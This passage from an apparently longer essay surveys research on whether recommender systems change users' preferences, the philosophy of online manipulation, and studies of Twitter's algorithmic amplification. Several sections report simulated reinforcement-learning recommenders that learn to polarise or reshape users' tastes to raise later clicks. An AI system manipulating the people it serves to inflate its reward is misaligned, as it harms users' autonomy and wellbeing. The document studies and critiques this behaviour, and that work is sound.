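They also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always made that type of user more interested in the topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how well the top article suited them. The researchers used population-based training on 20 recommenders, comparing them every ten steps on how accurately they predicted clicks. Over 20 trials, this method produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed the users faster and moved their interests further. Among recommenders with an accuracy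 above 60%, those trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

One remedy was to rotate the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that each left a copy before it could benefit from the effects of its earlier actions there. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that plans explicitly. They describe two ways a recommendation can lead to a reward. In the intended way, the user clicks on the recommended article and the system is rewarded. In the second, the article changes the user's interests, which makes later clicks more likely. "User tampering" means using the second way to increase long-term engagement. By their definition, a system does this if its recommendations differ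 from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition excludes a system that changes people only by accident.

In their simulation, a Q-learning system recommends 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Showing this user right-wing articles makes them more likely to click left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. This assumption simplifies a 2018 finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

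For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, the trained system recommended left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, even though the user rarely clicked them. For the rest of the session it recommended left-wing articles, which the user now clicked much more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarise centrists, so it recommended what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users who were not part of its training.

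Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to whichever source had done best. It earned about as much reward as the tampering strategy. They find this worrying because training kept leading to the harmful strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that a company would lose little by ruling out tampering, at least in this simulated world. They used a basic form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best strategy. Industrial systems use neural networks, which have no such guarantee and might never find that strategy.

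### Predicting a shift before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. First, they train a model on past data to predict which item a user will choose from a list. The model has to estimate the user's current preferences and base its prediction on that estimate, so it also learns how preferences change from one choice to the next. The companies then use the model to simulate users, run the new recommender on them, and see where their preferences end up.

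The next problem is deciding which preference shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define bad shifts directly. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, which is how preferences would change if the feed were random.

They measure the departure by taking the items a user chose under the new recommender and valuing them twice, first by the preferences the user now has and then by the safe ones:

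Departure = total over all steps of (value by current preferences − value by safe preferences)

If the recommended items are worth much more to a user by their current preferences than by their initial or natural ones, the user enjoys the items only because the recommender has changed what the user wants. Training can penalise such shifts by rewarding the system for the items' value by the initial and natural preferences as well as by the current ones.

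The test used simulated users who chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a system could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows average scores over 1,000 of these users.

| System | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
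| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted system, but with items that users would originally have found worthless. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would agree, because the reinforcement learner's engagement fell by 30%, to less than the ordinary short-sighted system achieved.

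These scores were calculated with perfect knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences change. Scores estimated with the learned model instead were too high for the unpenalised system, but they still ranked the two reinforcement learners correctly.

The definition of "safe" is the weakest part of the proposal. A random feed also influences users, and it's not obvious that the tastes it produces are more their own. The method would also penalise a system for introducing someone to a subject they come to love, a drawback Carroll and colleagues accept for the sake of caution. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the related problem that, if a system is judged by an old model of its users, someone who becomes interested in politics independently would keep getting a feed with hardly any politics in it. Carroll and colleagues' method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and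 nobody can check that assumption on a real platform because the preferences can't be observed.

All three teams used only simulated users, whose tastes they programmed to change. Their results show what certain kinds of training do when recommendations can change preferences, but not how easily real preferences change.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Carroll's co-authors, has made the best-known claim that this is already happening. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes it from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that the better way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show users what they like, as most people assume it does. He says that people with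 extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the results. According to Computing's *Social media*, Russell said in the BBC's Reith Lectures that these algorithms have already done more than any dictator in history to change what people take in.

A click-maximising system gains from a user who reliably clicks, like the user in the example whose interest in topic B rises to 0.80. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable but generates no clicks. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, less random choices also meant more engagement, which is close to Russell's mechanism, but the researchers built that link into the simulation. A system does benefit directly from predictability when engineers reward it for accuracy, as in Krueger and colleagues'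 news recommender.

The forum post accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but argues that current ones probably don't. Changing people's preferences is difficult, and the gain might be tiny compared with showing them things they already like. The post also distinguishes new preferences from new information. A platform has good reason to introduce someone to a channel with hundreds of videos because they may watch many of them, even if their tastes stay the same.

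The simulations support the logic of Russell's claim, but there is no direct evidence that a deployed feed has learned to do this. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much real systems influence preferences in unwanted or manipulative ways. The claim is true only if real systems in some way favour long-run gains and users' tastes respond to what a feed shows.

### How short-sighted are real systems?

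Most deployed recommenders optimise only for the user's immediate response. A value model like X's has no term for how a post might change the person who sees it. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, describes one-step models as the traditional approach and says that reinforcement learning on the largest platforms "remains scarce". Exploring hundreds of millions of items takes too long, and replacing a working system is expensive and risky. On these facts alone, Russell's algorithm would have no way to learn the strategy.

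But companies also choose between algorithms, using launch tests and longer comparisons, some of which measure retention. Krueger and colleagues' tests had a similar outer layer of selection, which rewarded long-run effects that no individual agent was trying to achieve. A ranking algorithm that happened to make users easier to satisfy could win a launch test without anyone knowing why.

Whether it would win depends on how fast tastes change compared with the length of the test. Suppose interest in topic B grows a hundred times more slowly than in the earlier example, so that B catches up with A after about 400 showings instead of five, or about 16 days at 25 showings a day. B would lose a typical two-week launch test but win a two-month one.

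*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month Pinterest experiment with about 12 million users in each group. The new version took account of whether people would return to posts they had saved, and it increased clicks on those return visits by 0.95% to 1.42%. The gain was larger over seven days than on the same day. This shows that engineers can make a system favour long-run effects without reinforcement learning, by training an ordinary model to predict something that happens later.

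Tests on this scale can also detect very small effects. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that a change at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, raised daily users by 0.069%. It also says that retention is notoriously hard to improve and that most changes to a mature algorithm have a negligible or negative effect on long-term engagement. This weakens the case for selection, because a company can choose only among the versions its engineers write, and few of these affect retention much. The team attributes its gain to reviving interests that biased training had suppressed. If so, selection for retention can favour a feed that better serves people's existing tastes, and retention figures alone don't show whether a feed is serving those tastes or changing them.

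Real systems also plan ahead more than they used to. In 2019 the New Statesman quoted Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, on a new YouTube algorithm called Reinforce, which was designed to broaden users' tastes and so keep them watching for longer. Chen said that it could lead users "towards a different state", which the magazine found sinister. "State" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning for the situation the system faces, so the remark is better evidence that YouTube was planning ahead than that it had changed anyone's tastes.

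Kuaishou has published several such systems. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes one that learns to shorten the time between a user's visits over an indefinite period. The company has fully launched it and reports steady improvements in retention. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes another, designed to increase the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. When Kuaishou gave it to 20% of users of its short-video feed in late 2024, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the paper describes as a large gain for a platform of that size.

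A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can still have a short horizon. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model, partly trained by reinforcement learning to match users' preferences, that performed as well as Kuaishou's whole multi-stage system. Kuaishou tested it for one week. Ben Ayed and colleagues' system plans only until the user leaves. On a video platform, it increased the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. It learned from simulated users whose underlying interests stayed fixed throughout each session, so it could learn which sequences of videos hold people's attention but not how to give them new long-term interests. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest trained a model on rewards that arrive after the immediate action and tested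 it for three to four weeks on 1.5% of its home feed's traffic.

The objection is therefore correct for most ranking models but no longer for all of them, and it doesn't account for how companies choose among them. It still makes Russell's version less likely, because a system that plans how to change someone over months needs a long horizon, enough data to detect the effect, and users who respond strongly enough to make the effort worthwhile.

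### Do real tastes change?

The most direct field evidence comes from music. For *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew relatively little about electronic music. After four weeks without recommendations, the participants listened to a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. Half heard a wide variety of electronic music, and the other half heard only trance. They then went another four weeks without recommendations. The researchers analysed the answers of the 94 participants who took part regularly enough.

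At the start, about three-quarters of participants scored at least 3 out of 5 for openness to electronic music. By the end, 86% of the varied group and 82% of the trance group did. Openness was detectably higher just after the four weeks of listening than at the start, but a month later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Porcaro and colleagues conclude that the influence fades quickly once the recommendations stop. The variety of the music made no clear difference to openness, though people in the varied group were keener to explore the playlists afterwards.

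A test of unconscious associations found that participants' feelings about electronic music became slightly more neutral, not warmer. In the final survey, they said they appreciated the genre more than before, but they were relying on their memory of how they had felt three months earlier. Everyone in the experiment heard electronic music, so there is no comparison group to show how much repeating the same questions affected the results. The researchers also chose the tracks themselves, without trying to maximise engagement. At most, the experiment is evidence that a few weeks of recommendations can make people temporarily more willing to listen to something unfamiliar.

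The evidence for video and news is less direct. In the MovieLens experiment, participants' beliefs about particular films changed. On X, the ranked feed led to lasting changes in whom people follow, but the accounts they follow also determine what they see next, so a change in what they are shown can last even if their tastes stay the same.

Large platforms could run a better experiment with the holdout groups they already keep. They could give two random groups different rankings for six months, then move both to the same feed and compare what people choose over the following months. If the shared feed ignored each person's earlier clicks, a lasting difference could not be explained by what the feed was offering or what the system knew about its users. Habit or changed beliefs might still explain it, so the platforms would need to test for those too.

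## When influence on preferences counts as manipulation

Changing someone's tastes is not wrong in itself. Teachers, friends and radio presenters change what people like, often for the better. A recommender can't avoid influencing its users, because it has to rank some item first.

Every feed must have some order, but a company can still choose an order that wrongs its users. Some writers defend nudges, which are small changes to the way a choice looks, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. They argue that any arrangement of the food influences what people choose, so picking one on purpose isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man who uses the crush to push a rival out of the door, making him late for a job interview, has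 still done something wrong.

Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from acceptable influence. The distinction has legal consequences because European Union law bans some manipulative design. Manipulation can also occur without changing preferences, as when someone manipulates a shopper into buying a coat without changing her taste in coats.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. It contrasts manipulation with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a manager who wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that summer evenings bring more customers, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them. If she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, she is coercing them. In both cases the staff understand what she is doing and why they respond as they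 do. If she manipulates them, they lack that understanding, because she has interfered with how they make up their minds.

An influence can be open even if people don't know the psychology behind it. Smokers, for example, can guess why cigarette packets carry frightening pictures. But suppose the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put the pictures there, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead. The influence would then be hidden, because people's usual assumptions would mislead them.

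Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and they are more effective when they target a particular person's weakness. But Susser and colleagues treat exploitation and targeting as means of manipulation, and hold that the only strictly necessary condition is that the influence is hidden. They imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees that she shouldn't drink tonight. Her friends secretly arrange for her to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and she stays sober. On their account, her friends have manipulated her, even though she made the choice she thought best. If her friends had openly waved martinis at her, they would only have tempted her. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three philosophers describe the loss of autonomy as a deeper harm than any financial loss.

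Susser and colleagues' clearest online example of manipulation comes from advertising. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", so that advertisers could reach them then. Facebook denied that the purpose was to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that targeting teenagers this way would be manipulative.

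### Influence that ignores reasons

Some manipulation seems to happen openly. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see that he is trying to make her feel guilty, but she cancels the trip anyway. Susser and colleagues deny that such cases are manipulation. They argue that the father coerced his daughter if she couldn't resist, and that otherwise she acted on a bad reason.

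Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) gives an example that is harder to explain in this way. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion, and she knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still resents the media and the left more after each visit. No one has threatened her, and she hasn't accepted a bad argument. Klenk adds that if seeing through an influence stopped it from being manipulation, the easiest remedy would be to educate the public, and the people doing the influencing could carry on as before.

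Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how hard this is to make precise. A literal reading covers subliminal advertising as films portray it but leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which people do think about. If the idea instead covers any influence that doesn't offer a reason, then dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation. In a 2025 version of this idea, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's ability to reason while interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Clickbait fits this description well, because the headline appeals to a sensible wish to be informed by promising important news, but the article contains nothing worth knowing.

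Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A person acts manipulatively if they use some method to make another person do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the other person may have for doing so. This definition covers Marianne whether or not she understands the algorithm. It also covers most engagement-based ranking, because a ranking formula's term for predicted comments rewards a thoughtful post and a misleading one equally if both will draw a comment. Penalties for clickbait suggest that a company cares at least a little about users' reasons. However, the definition is so broad that meeting it doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children in this sense and suspects that they are often right to.

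### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) look for features of manipulation that researchers could test. They identify four that definitions of manipulation tend to use, but do not combine them into a definition of their own.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the recommendations through the user's preferences to the reward, the system has an incentive to change those preferences. It may never act on that incentive, for example because it has too little data to learn how.

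Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that the system is in effect planning how its behaviour will affect its objective, not that it is conscious. One proposed test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people about this is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand the system, or agree that it changed them because the question suggested it. Carroll and colleagues think some covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, so their view is closer to Susser's than to Klenk's.

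Harm is the hardest to establish. Under one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. For a feed, the alternative could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no platform at all, and the same feed could be harmful compared with one of these and beneficial compared with another.

### Does engagement ranking manipulate?

Critics of engagement-based ranking can combine these ideas into an argument:

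1. Users cannot see how the ranking influences them.
2. The ranking works through weaknesses in how they make decisions.
3. It serves the company's ends.
4. Hidden influence that works through people's weaknesses to serve someone else's ends is manipulation.
5. Therefore, engagement-based ranking manipulates its users.

Premise 1 is plausible for individual posts and most users, although it is no secret that apps choose posts to hold people's attention, and X even publishes its weights. A cigarette warning can be open even if smokers don't understand the psychology of disgust, so perhaps a feed can be open even if users don't understand machine learning. But users can know a feed's general aim without knowing why they are seeing a particular post. Someone who sees a furious post at the top of their feed may assume that it is important, as they might with a story on a newspaper's front page,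 when it is there because similar users replied to it. Brown cites research showing that people invent their own theories of how feeds work, and that these are often wrong. Premise 1 is false of someone as well informed as Marianne, though she is no less affected.

Premise 2 is only partly true. A value model can promote a good recipe or a moving obituary as easily as an insult, and even *Digital Addiction* attributed less than a third of use to poor self-control. But a system that uses a weakness whenever this increases engagement is still exploiting it, even if the system often increases engagement in other ways. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that draws people into a long video series, which they finish only because they have already spent so much time on it. They also note that researchers lack reliable tools for measuring manipulation, so nobody can say what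 share of recommendations works like this.

A defender can accept premise 3 but deny that it matters, since a grocer also sells fruit for profit and customers are usually glad of it. The company's interests do overlap with the user's, but as in the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, they diverge once the content is tempting enough. A company that ranks content to maximise time spent will then serve itself at the user's expense. This makes the influence worse, but it isn't what makes it manipulative on Susser's definition, since the friends who shared articles about calories had no selfish motive.

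The most serious problem is that premise 4 omits intention. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional, because people expect to be affected by accidents and by their surroundings, but not by someone secretly meddling in their decisions. When a feed makes a man angry, probably no one at the company intended it.

The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate others without intending to, if they intend a result and are reckless about how they get it. Companies intend to increase engagement, so by this standard they could manipulate users if they are reckless about how they do it. Carroll and colleagues note that companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, so they can hardly claim not to know what their ranking favours without such corrections.

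The system might also have intent in the limited sense that it plans. An ordinary model that predicts the next click hardly qualifies. The recommender in *User Tampering* is a better candidate because it learned to polarise its users to get later clicks, but it existed only in a simulation.

Some philosophers would drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post, defends a concept of manipulation without intention, so that the algorithm itself can be the manipulator. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues consider adjusting existing theories slightly, treating the question as unimportant so long as calling machines manipulative helps people make sense of them, or changing the concept to fit machines better. They tentatively prefer the last option.

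Without a requirement that the influence be non-accidental, a recommendation made at random could count as manipulation if it happened to upset someone. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* bases this requirement on function, so an influence can be non-accidental because of what the system is for, even if nobody intended that particular effect. This suits ordinary ranking models, which exist to produce clicks and comments but don't plan. It doesn't excuse the company, since Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

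The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than line 5. Engagement-based ranking manipulates some people some of the time, mainly when it works through a weakness they would want to resist and they don't realise why they are seeing particular content.

### Four cases

Suppose a music service adds one jazz track to each playlist of a woman who listens only to pop, because people with broader tastes cancel less often. A few months later she loves jazz. She could hear every track and skip it, and listening to jazz is the best way to discover reasons for liking it. She would probably not feel manipulated if she learned why the service did this. On Klenk's definition, however, the service acted manipulatively if it would have played anything that reduced cancellations, because its motive was careless even though the result was good. This seems too strict, which suggests that the quality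 of what people receive matters as well as the attitude behind it.

The second case is a man with no interest in politics who comments on a clip of people shouting at a council meeting. His feed then shows him more clips like it. Six months later, he looks forward to being angry and thinks he is just following the news. If the clips are trivial or misleading, this meets nearly every definition of manipulation, because the influence is hidden, works through his quick temper and gives him no good reason to be angry. The case also fits Robert Noggle's older account from 1996, in which manipulators make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the proper standards, for example by provoking anger that the situation doesn't justify.

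But if the clips show real corruption, the user's anger may be justified, and his earlier indifference may have been the failing. A diagram of the system's incentives would be the same whether or not the corruption was real, so someone has to judge the content. If the system only predicted his next comment, it had no plan to change him, and any case for intent has to rely on the company's recklessness.

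In the third case, a woman's feed gradually replaces celebrity gossip with marathon training, because runners open the app every morning. A year later, she runs too and is glad of the change. On Susser's definition, her gladness doesn't settle whether the feed manipulated her, any more than the drinker's sobriety did. It seems to be some evidence that the change wasn't harmful, but not proof, because people can also be glad of changes that damaged their judgement, as members of a cult often are. The evidence is stronger if she is still glad after learning how and why the feed changed her.

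Finally, suppose a company quietly moves insulting posts down everyone's feed, and users become less hostile. This is manipulation under Susser and colleagues' general definition, which covers any intentional hidden influence. It isn't under their test for nudges, which also requires the influence to exploit a weakness, because moving insults down the feed removes a temptation. The test for nudges gives the more sensible answer, but secrecy is still a fault, because users can't object to a change they don't know about. The company could largely fix this by announcing the change and letting people turn it off. If it believed the change would work only in secret, that would be a reason to suspect manipulation.

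### Which self should judge?

A man who has learned to enjoy outrage would want to keep a feed that he would once have objected to. Whether the feed harmed him depends on whether his earlier or his current preferences count.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model of reinforcement learning scores everything that happens with one fixed reward function. Their model gives a person a different reward function for each state of mind, so the same event can have several scores.

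In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first showing −100. After that he likes them and scores each further showing +100. If the system adds up the scores as Bob gives them, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting him is the best strategy when there are at least three showings. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly add up scores this way, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

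Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would act to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. This standard can also make someone miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. A system that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step would score −10 points by his new preferences.

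The paper compares eight standards, each of which can fail.

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can trap people in views they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further |
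| The person's at each moment, if the system causes no change in them | Often leaves the system with almost nothing it may do |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Can still favour clickbait |
| Those of one chosen self, such as the reflective one | Someone has to decide which self is the right one |
| Those of every self they could become | Often allows only inaction |

The last standard is the most cautious. Write V(π, θ) for the total value of a strategy π as judged by a person in state of mind θ. The strategy is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every θ the person could reach:

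V(π, θ) ≥ V(doing nothing, θ)

The system then chooses a strategy that passes this test and can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. It may influence people, but only in ways that none of their possible selves would regret. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the test, because his original self rejects every conspiracy video.

Bob's example also shows why mathematics can't settle whose preferences count. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with exercise videos that he hates until he gets fit, the numbers could be the same, but many people would now side with the later Bob. These examples are deliberately small, and they prove only that each standard can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people with no theory of whose preferences count manage to help friends whose preferences change.

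### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin would let users decide which changes to their preferences are welcome. They object to methods that penalise any departure from how preferences would "naturally" develop, because some people are happy for a recommender to change them. Only a person's second-order preferences, which they call meta-preferences, can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so he would welcome a service that gave him a taste for them.

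People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin and colleagues call these "preference-change preferences" and argue that the means matter as well as the result. Someone might want to care more about politics and be willing to read about it, but not want a feed to make them care by making them angry.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could act on such wishes by warning users about how an item might change them and asking for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell users what it has inferred they like, so that a person whose history suggests a love of 1970s musicals could say that this was a mistake. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose asking a simpler question: how much time would someone want to spend on Facebook next month? They add that companies could ask again after a change to learn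 whether the person approves of it.

Asking whether a person approves of a change both before and after it happens is a better test than asking only once. The man who learned to enjoy outrage would probably have said no beforehand, so his later enjoyment wouldn't be enough to pass. But the test is too strict for some good changes, because people can't consent in advance to an interest they can't yet imagine. The new runner, for example, might have refused a feed full of marathons.

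Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could also change a user's second-order preferences, and then change their other preferences with their permission. They consider second-order preferences more stable than ordinary ones, but how easily a recommender could shift them is unknown. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak wish to be different shouldn't automatically override a strong desire. They also question the common view that a person's true preferences are the ones they form calmly with full information, because some people feel most themselves when they are emotional. Companies also have a financial reason not to ask users about their second-order preferences, since many might say that they want to spend less time on the app.

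### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown thinks feeds both help and hinder people in being themselves. He holds that being oneself requires both acting on desires one endorses and understanding what those desires are.

Current feeds do badly on the first requirement because they learn mainly from behaviour, which is a poor guide to the desires people endorse. A feed may therefore keep showing people what they are trying to give up.

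But a feed can also help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle has warned against relying on algorithms to find out what is in our own minds, because we have to make up our minds ourselves. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted House to question her sexuality, but that she answered the question herself rather than simply accepting what the algorithm suggested.

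People may misread what their feeds reveal about them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed contains a lot of content for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts avoiding her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the content because of her neighbourhood. An explanation that the posts are popular with "users like you" wouldn't help her, because she needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her address. House might have been misled in the same way, and a single real case can't show how often feeds lead people to the truth about themselves.

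Giving users more control would help with the first requirement but could interfere with the second. If Spotify had played only what House asked for, she might never have seen the playlist. Brown proposes that the system show users the pattern it has detected, for example that they often engage with content popular among LGBTQ+ people, and let them choose whether to see more of it. Designers would have to do this carefully, because the message could reveal something private to anyone else who saw the screen.

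## What engagement ranking shows more of, and whether it narrows what people see

Researchers have trouble isolating what ranking promotes, much as Farah couldn't tell whether her feed reflected her behaviour or her address. If a man's feed is full of angry political posts, the algorithm may have favoured them, but he may also follow a lot of angry people, or there may have been an election that week.

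### Amplified compared with what?

To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers ask whether it amplifies a kind of content, meaning that it shows that content more often than some baseline would. Others use the word more loosely. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, found three meanings in proposed laws and policy papers. An "amplified" post can be any post that the platform showed, or one that the user didn't ask for or whose appearance they can't explain. Only the third meaning involves comparing how far a post spread with how far it would have spread if the platform had worked differently.

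The claim that a platform amplifies a topic is meaningful only if it specifies a baseline. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts that post equally often, only one of which covers football. A chronological feed would give football 1% of the space. Her ranked feed gives it 20%, because she reads every match report. When a researcher asks, she says she would like 30%. The ranked feed shows her 20 times as much football as the chronological feed would, but a third less than she wants.

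The chronological feed is the usual baseline for measuring amplification, but it isn't neutral. It rewards constant posting, has no defence against spam and, as Stray and his co-authors point out, can contain more content that almost breaks the rules. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new upload would be useless. Partly for this reason, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) concludes that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommenders. A researcher could instead use an earlier version of the platform's algorithm, or a standard one from a textbook, but there is no better reason to treat either as neutral. The choice of baseline matters less for overtly harmful content because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* argues, amplifying it is undesirable whatever the baseline.

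### Which parties Twitter amplified in 2020

Twitter had an unusually good baseline in the 1% of users it had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, who all worked for the company as employees or consultants, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They defined amplification as:

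Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 15% of people with the ranked feed and 10% of people with the chronological one, their amplification is 50%.

The researchers applied this to tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties. In six of the countries, it increased the reach of the largest mainstream party of the right more than that of its rival on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where reach rose by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it rose by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany was the only country with no clear difference.

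Yet individual right-wing politicians gained no more, on average, than individual left-wing ones. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. For example, if ranking raises every politician's reach from 10 users to 15, a party whose two politicians never share an audience sees its reach grow from 20 to 30, or by 50%. But if a party's two politicians reach the same 10 users on the chronological feed and have no users in common on the ranked one, the party's reach grows from 10 to 30, or by 200%.

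Huszár and colleagues also tested the common belief that algorithms favour political extremes. In countries where far-left or far-right parties had many legislators, ranking generally amplified those parties less than moderate ones. For American news, the result depended on who rated the outlets' political leanings. Using one set of ratings, Twitter amplified partisan sources on both sides more than centrist ones, but using another, it amplified the partisan left least of all.

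The study did not establish why the right gained more, and the parties may have used Twitter differently. It also describes an earlier version of the platform, which has since changed its owner, name and ranking system. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) mentions a later test, run with 120 automated accounts during the 2024 American election, in which right-leaning accounts gained most from recommendations to people who didn't follow them.

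### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they would have chosen the extra content for themselves, which a comparison with a chronological feed can't show. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

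Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered it political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it was hostile to the other political side, and said how it made them feel about each side. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

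| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 | |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 | |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 | |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 | |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
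| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Anger in the tweets rose most, by 0.47 standard deviations, which would take a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Readers might see anger where there was none, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results. The ranked feed made readers happier as well as angrier, so it was more emotional in general, not just more unpleasant.

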